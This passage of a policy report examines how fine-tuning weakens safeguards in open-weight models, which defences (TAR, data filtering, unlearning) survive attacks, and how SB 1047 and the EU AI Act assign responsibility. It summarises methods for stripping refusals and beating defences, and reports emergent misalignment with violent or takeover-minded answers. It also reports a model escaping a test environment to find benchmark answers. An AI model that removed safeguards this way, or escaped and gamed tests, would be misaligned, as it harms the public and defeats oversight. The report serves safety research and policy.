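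OpenAI's fine-tuning service had more protection by 2025. *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency* (2025) describes a safety evaluation recorded in the service's log and reports that GPT-4o-mini was on average safer after training on harmless data, though the results varied widely. This is encouraging for ordinary customers, but it is little evidence about customers who try to defeat the checks. Davies, Winsor and colleagues (2025), in *Fundamental limitations in defending LLM finetuning APIs*, tested OpenAI's service for the UK AI Security Institute and concluded that existing defenses against such customers were ineffective.

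If these checks fail, the host can still withdraw the fine-tuned model. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, safeguards are much easier to remove from open-weight models than from closed ones.

### When harmless training weakens safeguards

The Alpaca and Dolly results in the 2023 experiments suggested that a business could damage a model's safeguards by accident. For example, a company might train a model to tutor high school students without realizing that the training had also made the model more willing to discuss weapons.

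More recent work suggests that the effect is less predictable. In *Safety Measurements for Fine-tuned LLMs Should be Grounded in Capability*, Vishnubhotla, Dawkins and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned four small models on five harmless datasets. On the four datasets with checkable answers, such as school mathematics and science questions, they tracked accuracy and safety over five passes through the data. Safety usually worsened during the first two passes and then improved. Both 8-billion-weight models finished about as safe as they had started, one smaller model became safer, and only the smallest became more harmful on average. The final version was generally the most accurate, so a business would be most likely to use it.

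Vishnubhotla and colleagues also found that some of their models, having learned to answer multiple-choice questions with a single letter, answered dangerous requests with single letters too. Llama Guard, a model that many researchers use to judge safety, marked many of these useless replies as unsafe. Other studies may therefore have reported a loss of safety when the model had only lost the ability to hold a conversation.

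This doesn't account for the 2023 results, which came from general datasets and a different judge. Fine-tuning can weaken safeguards by accident, but how much depends on the model, the data, the length of training and who scores the answers. A developer therefore can't predict from one test how training by thousands of customers will affect the safeguards, and a customer has good reason to repeat the safety tests on the finished product.

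### OpenAI's attempt to make its own model dangerous

Before publishing the weights of gpt-oss-120b in August 2025, OpenAI fine-tuned the model for harm to learn what the worst misuse might be. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025) assumed a generous adversary budget (the data, compute, money and skill available to the person modifying the model). This adversary had expert staff and could spend millions of dollars on computing, but could not have built a comparable model from scratch.

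The researchers first trained the model to stop refusing. Its refusal rate on unsafe requests fell to nearly 0%, and it performed as well as before on general benchmarks. They then tried to improve its abilities in biology and hacking.

On one set of questions about creating biological threats, the released model scored about zero because it refused every time. The fine-tuned version scored above the approximate expert baseline of 20%. A regulator who saw only the first score might have concluded that the model had no knowledge of the subject. Fine-tuning was less effective at adding skills the model lacked, and the fine-tuned model still did worse than human experts at finding mistakes in laboratory procedures. Compared with o3, a closed OpenAI model, it scored one point better on one of four internal biology tests and worse on the other three.

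The extra training made little measurable difference to the model's hacking performance. The original model had not refused any of the test tasks, so there were no refusals to remove, and most of its failures came from general weaknesses such as poor time management. Without hints, neither it nor o3 could complete any of the exercises that simulated an attack on a whole network.

The *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) concludes that even the fine-tuned model did not reach OpenAI's "High" level of danger. In biology, a model reaches that level if it gives novices meaningful help in creating known threats. The finding contributed to OpenAI's decision to release the weights.

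OpenAI was judging its own product, and Wallace and colleagues acknowledge that they used fairly simple surrounding software and might have missed some of the model's ability. They also did not fine-tune the rival open-weight models they used for comparison, so they probably underestimated what those could do. Their test is still much better than counting refusals in the released version. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* also calls malicious fine-tuning necessary for assessing the worst an open-weight model could do.

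The result was reassuring because the model wasn't capable enough to be very dangerous, even though its safeguards had failed almost completely. The same test on a more capable model could give a much worse result, and CAISI found that GLM-5.2, released ten months later, had overall abilities similar to those of GPT-5.2, a closed model from December 2025. Wallace and colleagues warned that even small open models might eventually reach the High level. They also cautioned against comparing each new model only with those already available, since a series of small increases could add up to a dangerous one.

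### Emergent misalignment

Fine-tuning can also change behavior that seems unrelated to the training data. In 2025, Betley and colleagues trained GPT-4o on computer code with security flaws. When they asked it about other subjects, some of its answers expressed a willingness to kill people or a desire to take over the world, although nothing in the training data mentioned either. They called this effect emergent misalignment.

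The effect was less common than the most striking examples suggested. *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (Schreiber and Goldstein, 2026) reports that the original study found misaligned answers 20% of the time on eight questions the researchers had picked for their interesting results, but only 6% of the time on 48 questions chosen in advance.

Schreiber and Goldstein repeated the experiment on GPT-4o and 12 open models. They trained one version of each model on insecure code and another on secure code, then compared the two to separate the effect of the flaws in the code from the effect of fine-tuning in general. Each version completed 240 unfinished sentences. For a sentence about what it would do after a betrayal, the version of DeepSeek-V3.1 trained on secure code described ending the friendship, while the version trained on insecure code described threatening the person with a gun.

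The misalignment appeared again in GPT-4o, but it appeared consistently in only two of the 12 open models, both of which had more than 200 billion weights. It generally appeared late in training, after the model had learned most of the coding task. In five of the seven training runs that produced it, stopping earlier prevented it while keeping at least 90% of what the model had learned about the task.

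The subject of the training matters too. Schreiber and Goldstein cite work in which insecure code had no such effect on Qwen3-32B, while harmful medical data produced misaligned answers about 42% of the time. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) reports a rate well under 1% in another replication on open models. *An Emergent Mirage* (2026) produced the effect but found it very sensitive to superficial features of the data. In its experiments, a difference in answer length largely explained why a few good examples at first seemed to cure a misaligned model almost immediately.

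*Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) reports that other researchers have nevertheless found emergent misalignment in four major families of open-weight models: Qwen, Llama, Gemma and Mistral. In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) call the result "broad (yet uneven)" because a model may answer one question alarmingly and the next normally.

This unpredictability is the main difficulty for a modification requirement. A developer could reasonably expect someone to remove its model's refusals, but it could hardly foresee that training on a particular set of flawed code would produce threats of violence. A test that measured only refusals could also miss the change, because the betrayal prompt did not ask for anything harmful. The person doing the fine-tuning is better placed to catch the problem, since they can test the model during training and stop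 early if necessary.

### Changes that leave the weights alone

People can also change a model's behavior without any training. In the Tech Against Terrorism pilot, requests with an openly harmful purpose succeeded 17% of the time. The rate rose to 42% when the group presented the same technical content as research. Schreiber and Goldstein cite a study in which examples in the prompt alone produced emergent misalignment at rates of 2% to 17% in medicine and security, though not with insecure code.

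New tools can add to a model's abilities as well as change its willingness. Wallace and colleagues attribute most of their biology gains to removing refusals and adding a web browser. The browser was little use for hacking, where the model did not try it 74% of the time and it helped only 4% of the time. Adding the same tool can therefore be an important modification in one field and a trivial one in another. The instructions and software around a model can also make it safer, as OpenAI's commercial ones did in the ExploitGym experiments.

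SB 1047's definition of post-training modification included adding new tools, which makes sense for a duty to test. Someone who wants to misuse a model will use whatever works, and a developer that tests only the model without tools may miss what it can do with a browser and a command line. The law could require developers to test with the tools a capable user would be likely to add, without expecting them to anticipate every product someone might build.

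A duty to make safeguards resist modification should be narrower, because a model that stopped working whenever it encountered unfamiliar software would be useless as an agent, and it would not be sensible to treat every customer who writes a new prompt as having modified the model. For prompts, it would be more useful to require that safeguards hold up when a user lies about the purpose of a request. A developer can test this before release without retraining the model.

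## Can a model be made to resist modification?

Researchers have tried two main ways to protect a model whose weights are public. They can train it so that its safeguards survive later fine-tuning, or they can keep dangerous knowledge out of it, so that fine-tuning has less to uncover. Safeguards trained to survive fine-tuning have mostly failed when other researchers tested them. Keeping out dangerous knowledge has worked much better, but mainly for biology and in small models. A developer that keeps its weights private has more options, because it can control the fine-tuning.

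### Training against simulated attacks

*Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* (Tamirisa, Bharathi et al., 2024) introduces a method called TAR (tampering attack resistance). During training, TAR repeatedly attacks a copy of the model, then adjusts the original so that the same attack would achieve less. It is designed for an attacker who has the weights and enough computing power for, for example, 500 steps of fine-tuning, where a step is one small adjustment of the weights. It doesn't try to stop someone with a large share of the computing power used for pre-training, since that person could train a model without safeguards.

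The developer first adds an ordinary safeguard. In the experiments on weapons knowledge, this scrambled the model's internal response to text on the dangerous subject. A second stage then looks for weights that make the following total as small as possible (with the paper's subscripts simplified):

λ₁ · E[ L₁(attack(θ), D₁) ] + λ₂ · L₂(θ, D₂)

- θ is the model's weights, and attack(θ) is the weights after a simulated fine-tuning attack.
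- D₁ is a collection of text on the dangerous subject.
- L₁ is a penalty for dangerous ability that remains after the attack. It is low when the attacked model is very unsure which word comes next in D₁.
- E means the average over the attacks that the training draws on.
- D₂ is a collection of harmless text, and L₂ is a penalty for lost usefulness.
- λ₁ and λ₂ set how much each penalty counts. For biology they were 4 and 1.

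The usefulness penalty has two parts:

L₂(θ, D₂) = average over x in D₂ of [ error(θ, x) + ‖h(θ, x) − h(θ₀, x)‖² ]

Here x is a passage of harmless text, and error(θ, x) measures how badly the model predicts the passage's words. The term h(θ, x) is the list of numbers the network computes internally while reading the passage, and θ₀ is the model before the second stage. The last term is the sum of the squared differences between the old and new lists, so it grows if the model begins to process harmless text differently.

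One training step works like this:

1. Take a sample of dangerous text from D₁.
2. Copy the model and attack the copy with 64 steps of fine-tuning.
3. Measure L₁ on the attacked copy and calculate which change to the weights would lower it. Do the same for several attacks and average the results.
4. Take a sample of harmless text from D₂ and calculate which change to the original weights would lower L₂.
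5. Combine the two changes in proportion to λ₁ and λ₂, move the original weights slightly in that direction, and discard the attacked copies.

Suppose a model had only one weight, currently 2.0. An attack moves the copy's weight to 2.5, where L₁ has a slope of 0.3. L₂ has a slope of −0.2 at 2.0. The combined slope is 4 × 0.3 + 1 × (−0.2) = 1.0, so a step size of 0.01 moves the model's weight from 2.0 to 1.99. L₂ alone would have raised the weight, so this step sacrifices a little usefulness for more resistance.

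Like the real method, the example applies the slope found at the attacked copy directly to the original, as if the attack had just added a fixed amount to each weight. This shortcut avoids the much harder task of tracing exactly how a change to the original would affect all 64 steps of the attack.

For weapons knowledge, Tamirisa and colleagues ran 750 of these training steps on Llama-3-8B-Instruct, an open-weight model from Meta with 8 billion weights. They then attacked the resulting model in up to 26 ways and tested it on WMDP, a set of four-option multiple-choice questions about expert knowledge that is related to weapons work but not itself hazardous. Guessing scores 25%. The table gives the biology results. RMU and LLMU are unlearning methods, which try to erase knowledge from a finished model.

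| Version of the model | General knowledge | Biology questions before attack | Biology questions after attack (average) |
|---|---|---|---|
| No added safeguard | 67.3% | 70.5% | 70.5% |
| RMU | 65.8% | 31.2% | 64.9% |
| LLMU | 65.5% | 29.9% | 61.3% |
| TAR | 54.7% | 28.1% | 35.2% |

TAR did about as well on chemistry and hacking questions, where the attacked models scored 27.1% and 28.6%. Across the three subjects, it lowered general knowledge scores by an average of 10.6 points. It was much less effective at protecting refusals. After tampering, attempts to get harmful answers succeeded 63.9% of the time, compared with 72.5% for ordinary refusal training.

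An average over many attacks can hide a serious weakness, because an attacker needs only one that works. If 25 attacks left the biology score at 34% and one restored it to 65%, the average would still be 35.2%. Tamirisa and colleagues acknowledged that TAR's robustness varied against some kinds of fine-tuning, including methods that use less compute by training only a small number of added weights.

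### What happened when others repeated the tests

*On Evaluating the Durability of Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* (Qi, Wei and colleagues, 2024) tested TAR and an earlier defence called RepNoise, mostly against attacks that each defence's developers had said it could withstand.

RepNoise trains a model so that its internal response to harmful material resembles random noise. Its developers reported that the model still refused more than 90% of harmful questions after fine-tuning on up to 10,000 harmful examples. But their program always presented the examples in the same order, so repeating the attack could only give the same result. Qi and colleagues shuffled the examples and ran each attack five times. At two of the settings they tried, the most successful attack left the model almost as harmful as one with no defence.

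They repeated three of the original attacks on TAR in the same way. Tamirisa and colleagues had reported that two of these failed completely and that the third raised the biology score to about 45%. In the new tests, the best of five runs for each attack scored above 60%, close to the unprotected model's score.

An attacker can defeat an unreliable defence at little expense by repeating the attack. If each attempt has a 30% chance of success, five independent attempts give an 83% chance of at least one success. The attacker can keep a successful model and delete the rest, so a defence against deliberate misuse has to be judged by its worst result.

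The attacks also became more reliable when Qi and colleagues replaced the developers' own training program with a widely used one, or slightly changed the training schedule. They found that TAR's protection came partly from making the first few steps of fine-tuning unstable. When those steps went smoothly, the model relearned the material. Tamirisa and colleagues had seen a similar problem with another version of L₁, which disrupted an attack at the start but then let it recover. They chose their final version to avoid this.

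The standard test could also be misleading. The first public version of TAR scored about 25% on it in biology, no better than guessing. When the researchers put the same questions in the chat format the model was built for and read its full answers, it scored above 45% without any fine-tuning. A second version fixed this, but it often responded with nonsense when tested on harmless biology questions such as "What is microbiology?"

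The second version was also much less useful for other tasks. Its score on school mathematics problems fell from 74.4% to 4.8%, and its score on a programming test fell from 54.7% to 21.1%. On one test of harmful requests outside the protected subject, the share it followed rose from 4.3% to 18.8%.

Qi and colleagues think the work may still be useful, since a defence that fails against an expert may make modification harder for other people or prevent accidents. They want developers to make narrower claims, and compare these to the ratings given to safes. A "TL-15" safe has withstood an expert with a limited set of common tools for 15 minutes, which is much more informative to a buyer than the word "secure".

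More recent tests also give little support to defences of this type. In TamperBench, TAR lowered the worst harm score by 0.12 on the 0-to-1 scale. But even before tampering, the protected model scored about 18% on a demanding knowledge test, compared with about 45% for the unprotected one. Hossain and colleagues attribute 8 points of that gap to answers in the wrong format and the rest to wrong answers. They also applied seven defences to three models, and none both withstood the full set of attacks and kept the model useful. Two of the defences cut the Llama models' knowledge scores to between 7% and 9%, yet the models still scored high for harm after being attacked.

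Hossain and colleagues cite a review which found that developers of these defences often report resistance to thousands or tens of thousands of fine-tuning steps, while the most that outside testers have confirmed is several hundred. *TamperBench* used default settings for most of the defences, so better tuning might make them slightly more resistant, but the two defences it did tune still failed against a strong attack.

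A defence can also be too specialized. *Open-Weight LLM Fine-Tuning Defenses are Susceptible to Simple Attacks* (2026) reports that defences against fine-tuning can fail against simpler methods. *Beyond Harmful Fine-Tuning* argues that resisting harmful fine-tuning is only part of tamper resistance, because people who run a model themselves can often change its behavior more easily without altering the weights. A law that required testing only against fine-tuning would miss these other methods.

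### Leaving dangerous material out of training

Refusal training and TAR are both meant to make dangerous knowledge hard to use in a model that already has it. Pretraining data filtering removes the relevant documents before the model can learn from them. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Deep Ignorance* by training several models from scratch, each with 6.9 billion weights, on 550 billion tokens of text.

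The filter had two stages. The first searched each document for terms from a list that an AI model had compiled from 24,453 scientific papers and similar documents on risky biology. About 92% of the pre-training documents contained too few of these terms to need further review. In the second stage, a small AI classifier identified which of the remaining documents to remove, so that ordinary biology articles could stay. Filtering used less than 1% of the computing power needed for training.

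The researchers compared two filters. The stronger one removed every document with enough listed terms, without using the classifier. This removed 8.42% of the pre-training documents and 9.36% of those in a later, more selective stage of training. The weaker filter worked the same way in pre-training but used the classifier in the later stage, where it removed 4.96%. Both filters erred on the side of removing too much, and neither measurably reduced ability in unrelated subjects.

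O'Brien and colleagues then fine-tuned the filtered models on the kind of biology text that had been removed from their training data. The models substantially resisted up to 10,000 steps of fine-tuning on 305 million tokens, more than ten times what the defences added after training had withstood. Fine-tuning on harmless encyclopedia articles did not restore the knowledge, as one would expect if the models had never learned it.

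The researchers also found that always choosing the longest answer scored 46% on the standard WMDP biology questions, where random guessing would score 25%. To measure knowledge more accurately, they removed questions that other models could answer from the answer options alone, and added a test that did not show the model the options.

Still, 10,000 steps is not much for a serious attacker, and anyone who can run 100 steps can probably run several thousand. The fine-tuning took about 17 hours on two advanced chips, which would cost about $136 at an assumed $4 per chip-hour. It used roughly one token for every 1,800 used in the original training.

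Attackers may find good training data harder to get than computing power. O'Brien and colleagues note that the WMDP datasets and questions cost more than $200,000 to make, and that truly dangerous material would probably require rarer expertise. If so, filtering changes the attacker's task from removing a refusal, which takes a few examples, to teaching the model a specialized subject. But nobody knows how much expert data an attacker would need, and a state weapons program would already have some.

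Filtering is clearly weaker when someone supplies the missing information. O'Brien and colleagues wrote 1,000 questions based on the summaries of biology papers, and the filtered models did well when the prompt included the summary containing the answer. A model with a web browser might find such a document itself, and OpenAI found in its tests of gpt-oss-120b that a browser contributed to the model's gains in biology.

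O'Brien and colleagues reply that if a person can find the document with a search engine, the model adds less to what that person could do alone. This argument is persuasive for a simple fact but less so for a difficult paper, because a model that was not trained on virology may still be able to summarize a virology paper and explain its methods to a beginner.

Filtering also seems better at removing facts than at changing behavior. When other researchers removed toxic and harmful text from training data, their models were sometimes easier to trick than unfiltered ones. O'Brien and colleagues suspect that a model can be rude or overly obedient without specialized knowledge, whereas detailed virology comes from a small set of documents. They also tried adding false information about dangerous biology to the training data, but this was not clearly better than filtering alone and often raised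 the models' scores on the questions.

All of this evidence comes from small models that O'Brien and colleagues did not train to compete with commercial models of the same size, to hold conversations or to work as agents. The result may not hold for a much more capable model, which might use the chemistry and biology left in its training data to infer some of what the filter removed. A developer can't apply this defence to a finished model without paying for pre-training again.

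### Kimi K3.1 Pro

In October 2026, Moonshot tried removing dangerous material at a much larger scale with Kimi K3.1 Pro, an open-weight model built from Kimi K3, which has nearly 3 trillion weights. *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (Constantin, 2026) reports that K3 had escaped a test environment in August to look for a benchmark's answers online.

Moonshot noticed that its new model was getting better at hacking as training continued, although nobody had set out to teach it. Maier (2026), in *Kimi K3.1 Pro*, explains that the company traced the improvement to security material in the reinforcement learning tasks and in the general data used between pre-training and post-training. It removed this material from both and kept the ordinary programming tasks. For comparison, it also trained a version with the material left in.

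The company's test asked the models to exploit recently disclosed flaws in real software, with up to three attempts at each task.

| Model | Tasks solved |
|---|---|
| Kimi K3 | 33.3% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, as released | 81.0% |
| DeepSeek V4.1-Flash, a rival open-weight model | 85.7% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, without the removals | 90.5% |

The removals doubled the share of tasks that the model failed, from 9.5% to 19%. But they prevented only 9.5 of the 57.2 points that the new training would otherwise have added to K3's score, or about a sixth, so the released model is still far better at hacking than its predecessor.

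The method differed from the one in *Deep Ignorance*. The Kimi announcement describes K3.1 Pro as a post-trained version of K3, so the removals could not erase what K3 had learned in pre-training. The difference in subject may matter even more. Knowledge of a particular virus comes from a limited number of documents, but finding a flaw in a program draws on the same skills as fixing one. Removing everything useful for hacking would probably make the model bad at programming.

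Moonshot's figures also measure the model before anyone modifies it. They show how much ability the company left out, but not how quickly fine-tuning on security material could restore it. The model already scores 81%, so an attacker would not need to restore much.

Moonshot defends the release by arguing that open weights should not advance what AI can do in hacking, and that K3.1 Pro remains behind closed models that have been public for at least three months. It adds that the release also helps defenders, for example when they check old code that rarely gets a security review. Staying behind closed models is a reasonable way to limit the additional danger from one release, but the limit rises whenever a closed model improves. Moonshot also cannot block someone who misuses a downloaded copy of K3.1 Pro, as the developer of a closed model could.

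### Removing knowledge from a finished model

Unlearning is meant to give a developer the benefits of filtering without a new round of pre-training. The developer fine-tunes the finished model on two sets of text, one to forget and one to retain. RMU, for example, pushes the model's internal response to the first set toward random noise while keeping its response to the second set unchanged. Circuit breaking, a related method, redirects the internal response to harmful text so that it no longer resembles the original.

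These methods take little compute and do little damage to a model's other abilities. In the biology tests by Tamirisa and colleagues, RMU lowered the general knowledge score by 1.5 points and LLMU lowered it by 1.8. But the attacks restored most of the biology knowledge that the methods had appeared to remove. RMU had lowered the biology score by 39.3 points, and fine-tuning restored 33.7 of them, or 86%. For LLMU, fine-tuning restored 77% of the lost points.

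The usual explanation is that unlearning changes how a model uses its knowledge but leaves most of the knowledge in place. Consistent with this, O'Brien and colleagues found that circuit breaking quickly stopped working when they fine-tuned the model on harmless encyclopedia articles, which contained none of the biology the model was supposed to have lost. A company that fine-tuned such a model on its own documents could undo the protection without knowing it.

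Circuit breaking helped where filtering was weakest: it made it harder for a model to use dangerous information supplied in the prompt. When O'Brien and colleagues combined circuit breaking with filtering, the model resisted a wider range of attacks than with either method alone. But no combination they tested withstood an attack that both fine-tuned the model and supplied the information in the prompt.

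A developer's report that its model has "unlearned" a subject therefore means little unless the model still scores low after determined retraining.

### When the developer keeps the weights

*The Safety Gap Toolkit* (2025) notes that access limits and filters do not work once the weights are public. A developer that offers only hosted fine-tuning can still use both.

Screening customers' training examples has proved unreliable, and stricter screening would burden honest customers. If 10 of 10,000 fine-tuning jobs were malicious, and a screen caught 90% of those but wrongly flagged 1% of the rest, it would flag 9 malicious jobs and about 100 innocent ones. A company that rejected every flagged job would reject about 11 innocent jobs for each malicious one. If people reviewed the flagged jobs instead, the main burden on honest customers would be delay.

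The host can also change the training, for example by mixing safety examples into the customer's data or repairing the model's safeguards afterwards. Hossain and colleagues note that these measures work only where the host controls the fine-tuning, so they cannot protect downloaded weights.

Defences that fail on open-weight models may be more useful here, because a host can limit how much training a customer does. Hossain and colleagues tested a weak attack of at most 64 training steps, in which only 2% of the examples were harmful. A host could create similar conditions by capping training and screening out most of the harmful examples. Under this attack, a defence called Booster, which they had tuned for the purpose, cut one model's harm score from 0.56 to 0.07, but another's only from 0.56 to 0.41. A host would therefore need to test the defence on its own model.

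After training, the host can repeat its safety tests and compare the results with those of the original model. This should reveal most accidental damage, but not a hidden trigger like the one in the 2023 experiments. Monitoring catches some of what these tests miss. Because the host runs the model, it can check each request and answer with a separate classifier that the customer cannot remove.

If a company hosts its model, the main weakness of filtering could even become an advantage. O'Brien and colleagues suggest that the company could keep dangerous knowledge in a separate database instead of the weights, and let the model consult it only for trusted users. A vaccine laboratory could get help with virology that an anonymous customer could not. The developer of an open-weight model has to make the same choice for everyone.

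None of these controls work if someone steals the weights, so preventing theft is also a safeguard against modification. The usual precautions are to give few employees access, require more than one person to approve a copy, and keep the weights encrypted when they are not in use.

Developers can also use a large model's size to slow down a thief. A model with 3 trillion weights takes up about 3 terabytes at one byte each. Copying it over a connection of 10 gigabits per second takes 40 minutes. If the developer limits outgoing traffic to 10 megabits per second, which is enough for many text answers, the same copy takes about four weeks, and the security team has time to notice. The limit doesn't stop an employee who can leave with a copy on a storage drive, or an intruder who gains enough control to raise it.

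Private deployment also weakens these protections, because another organization then holds a copy and may guard it less carefully. So even a developer that keeps its weights private has a reason to filter its training data. If someone steals the model, the stolen copy will also lack whatever the developer kept out of the weights.

The table compares the defences for which researchers or developers have published test results.

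| Defence | Strongest test survived | Known failure | Cost to usefulness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tamper-resistant training (TAR) | Most of 26 fine-tuning attacks in its developers' tests, usually of 500 steps | Repeats of the same attacks, and small changes to them | 10.6 points of general knowledge on average; near-total loss of school mathematics in one version |
| Pretraining data filtering (*Deep Ignorance*) | 10,000 steps of fine-tuning on 305 million tokens | Dangerous information supplied in the prompt | No measurable loss in unrelated subjects |
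| Removal of security data (Kimi K3.1 Pro) | None involving modification; hacking score of 81% instead of 90.5% | Most of the hacking ability remains | Less help for security teams |
| Unlearning (RMU and LLMU) | A small number of the 26 attacks used on TAR | Most fine-tuning attacks | Less than 2 points of general knowledge |
| Circuit breaking | Dangerous information supplied in the prompt | Fine-tuning on harmless text | Minor |
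| Limits on hosted fine-tuning, with Booster | 64 steps with 2% harmful examples, on one of the models tested | Stronger attacks, and weaker protection on another model | Some loss of general knowledge; delays and false alarms for customers |

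## Who is responsible once the weights are public or someone else has changed the model?

Suppose a company publishes the weights of a capable model. A hobbyist downloads them, spends $200 removing the model's refusals and uploads the result. Someone in another country uses it to plan a cyberattack on a hospital. The company can't switch off the copy or repair its safeguards, and the hobbyist may be anonymous. If the company had kept the model on its own servers, it could have blocked the attacker's account and fixed the fault for everyone.

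SB 1047 combined three approaches available to lawmakers. They can exempt the developer from responsibility for copies it doesn't control, require it to take reasonable care before release against changes it could foresee, or move the duty to anyone who changes the model enough.

### Control, care and modification

SB 1047 exempted copies outside the developer's control from its shutdown requirement, because no developer can stop a copy on someone else's computer. Applied as a general rule, though, such an exemption would reward a company for publishing a dangerous model, since giving up control would free it from the duty to guard the model that it would have if it hosted it.

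A duty of reasonable care avoids this by applying before release, when the developer can still protect every copy at once. The *SB 1047 Section-By-Section Summary* defines reasonable care as the care a reasonable person would have taken in a similar situation. Developers can now foresee that someone will remove a model's refusals, but emergent misalignment is much harder to predict. SB 1047 also excluded harm from a model combined with other software if the model had not materially contributed to what that software could do. If a criminal group used a model to translate its emails and a separate program to attack a power station, the model's developer would not have been responsible.

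Moving the duty to the modifier places it on the person who knows what was changed and can test the result. This suits a company like Cursor, which spent heavily to retrain Kimi K2.5 and sells the product. The approach is harder to apply to hobbyists, because there has to be a way to decide which changes are large enough to shift the duty. Both SB 1047 and the European Union's rules use computing power as the measure.

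### The European one-third rule

The EU's AI Act places its duties on the "provider" of a general-purpose model, usually the company that develops the model and puts it on the European market. The Act doesn't specify when someone who modifies a model becomes a provider. Under the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025), they become the provider of the new version only if the modification significantly changes the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. As an indicative test, the Commission suggests checking whether the modification used more than a third of the computation used to train the original.

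Modifiers often don't know how much computation the original developer used. If they can't estimate it, they use a third of the relevant legal threshold instead, which is about 3.3×10²⁴ operations for a model with systemic risk and 3.3×10²² for other general-purpose models.

The European Commission chose a relative threshold because the same training data takes more computation on a larger model. A fixed number would cover someone who modified a large model but not someone who made the same change to a small one. The Commission also expects a change above the threshold to alter a model's systemic risk in ways the original provider could not reasonably foresee. This implies that the original provider should foresee many smaller changes, so it still has to consider fine-tuning that uses little computation.

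Cursor's Composer 2 shows how the rule would apply to a large modification. If Kimi K2.5 accounted for a quarter of the training behind Composer 2, as a Cursor employee said, then Cursor's own training used about three times as much computation as Kimi K2.5's. That is about nine times the European threshold, so Cursor would probably count as a provider if it offered the model in Europe. It would have to document only its own changes and new training data. But if the original model had systemic risk, the Commission would presume that the new version did too, and Cursor would have to notify the Commission and assess and reduce the risks itself.

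Who modified the model is less clear with hosted fine-tuning, because the customer supplies the examples but the host adjusts the weights and keeps them. The guidelines call for case-by-case assessment and suggest that control over the weights may be an important factor. That factor would often favor treating the host as the modifier, which is sensible because the host can test and withdraw the new version.

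In Europe, a developer that publishes a model under a free and open-source license can skip some of the documentation, unless the model is classified as having systemic risk. A developer can't avoid that classification by pointing to its safeguards. The Commission considers only whether the model is among the most advanced, and treats safeguards as part of what the provider must do about the risk. This is a good rule for open-weight models, since someone may remove the safeguards within a day of release.

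The guidelines are not binding. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively, though the Commission will base its enforcement on the guidelines. The Commission expects those who modify a model to become providers only in exceptional circumstances.

### What a compute threshold misses

A common estimate of the computation needed to train a model is:

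operations = 6 × number of weights × number of tokens

For each token, the model uses each weight in about two operations, a multiplication and an addition, to make its prediction. The training program uses each weight in about four more to work out how to adjust the weights.

Training a model with 70 billion weights on 15 trillion tokens therefore takes 6 × (70 × 10⁹) × (15 × 10¹²) = 6.3 × 10²⁴ operations. Fine-tuning all its weights on 10 million tokens takes 6 × (70 × 10⁹) × (10 × 10⁶) = 4.2 × 10¹⁸ operations, about 1/1,500,000 of the training computation. To exceed a third of the training computation, the modifier would need to fine-tune on more than 5 trillion tokens, 500,000 times as many.

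| Fine-tuning of the 70-billion-weight model | Operations | Share of the original training |
|---|---|---|
| 200,000 tokens, the California committee's estimate for 50 to 100 examples | 8.4×10¹⁶ | 0.0000013% |
| 10 million tokens | 4.2×10¹⁸ | 0.00007% |
| 305 million tokens, as in the longest *Deep Ignorance* attack | 1.3×10²⁰ | 0.002% |
| 5 trillion tokens | 2.1×10²⁴ | 33.3% |

The number of weights cancels out when one figure is divided by the other, so for this kind of fine-tuning the one-third rule compares only amounts of training data. Removing a model's refusals takes very little data, so the hobbyist would have no duties under the European rule. The same change would have fallen even further below SB 1047's threshold of 3×10²⁵ operations.

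Lowering the threshold would not solve this. A hospital might also use 10 million tokens to teach a model about radiology, so a threshold low enough to cover the hobbyist would regulate nearly everyone who fine-tunes a model as a developer. Because compute measures the amount of training and not its content, a threshold can identify companies that have effectively built a new model but not people who have made an existing one dangerous.

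A law could apply to anyone who knowingly removes safeguards against catastrophic misuse and publishes the resulting model, regardless of what the modification cost. The duty would have to depend on publication because developers and researchers also remove safeguards to test models, as OpenAI did before releasing gpt-oss-120b. Such a law would still be hard to enforce against anonymous uploaders. It might work better against businesses that build products on the modified models, since they can be identified and have customers and bank accounts.

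### The fight over open release in 2024

Many of SB 1047's opponents thought it would end the publication of powerful models. *Outcry from big AI firms over California AI kill switch bill* (2024) reported claims that the bill would drive start-ups out of California and prevent companies such as Meta from operating open-source models. Andrew Ng, who had led AI projects at Google and Baidu, said that if someone wanted regulations to stifle innovation, "one could hardly do better". Meta argued that developers could not publish weights without unmanageable legal risk.

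In Fortune that August, Fei-Fei Li, the Stanford computer scientist whom Newsom later chose as an adviser, objected that the bill would hold original developers responsible for misuse they could not predict. She also expected programmers to hesitate to build on a model that somebody might shut down. Open-source groups had similar worries. Many academics and volunteers depend on published models because they can't afford to train their own.

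Wiener and the bill's supporters replied that the shutdown duty did not apply to released copies outside the developer's control. In their summary, the supporters add that anyone who spent less than $10 million on fine-tuning would have had no obligations. They argue that developers already had to take reasonable care under ordinary tort law, which lets injured people sue for negligence, and that the bill only made this duty clearer. A member of the open-source community would have had a seat on the board overseeing the state's rules.

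The supporters were right that nobody building on a downloaded model would have faced a remote shutdown under the final enrolled text. Li's concern had some basis in earlier drafts.

The bill was also less of an immediate threat to open release than some feared. Meta's largest open-weight model at the time, Llama 3.1, had 405 billion weights and was trained on about 15.6 trillion tokens. By the formula above, its training took 3.8×10²⁵ operations, well under half the bill's threshold. But a successor trained with three times as many operations would have crossed it, so Meta had reason to worry about its next models.

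Li was right that SB 1047 would have kept the original developer responsible for cheap modifications by strangers. The supporters' point about tort law doesn't fully answer her objection. A negligence suit normally follows an injury, whereas the bill would have prohibited a developer from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk, and the attorney general could have gone to court before anyone was hurt.

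SB 1047 could have blocked the most dangerous open releases while allowing the rest, because its restrictions would have depended on what a model could do without its safeguards. A developer that removed the safeguards from its own model and found that it gave criminals little help, roughly as OpenAI did with gpt-oss-120b, would have had a strong argument that release was reasonable. If the model without safeguards could help a novice make a biological weapon, the developer would have had to keep the dangerous knowledge out of the model or keep the weights private.

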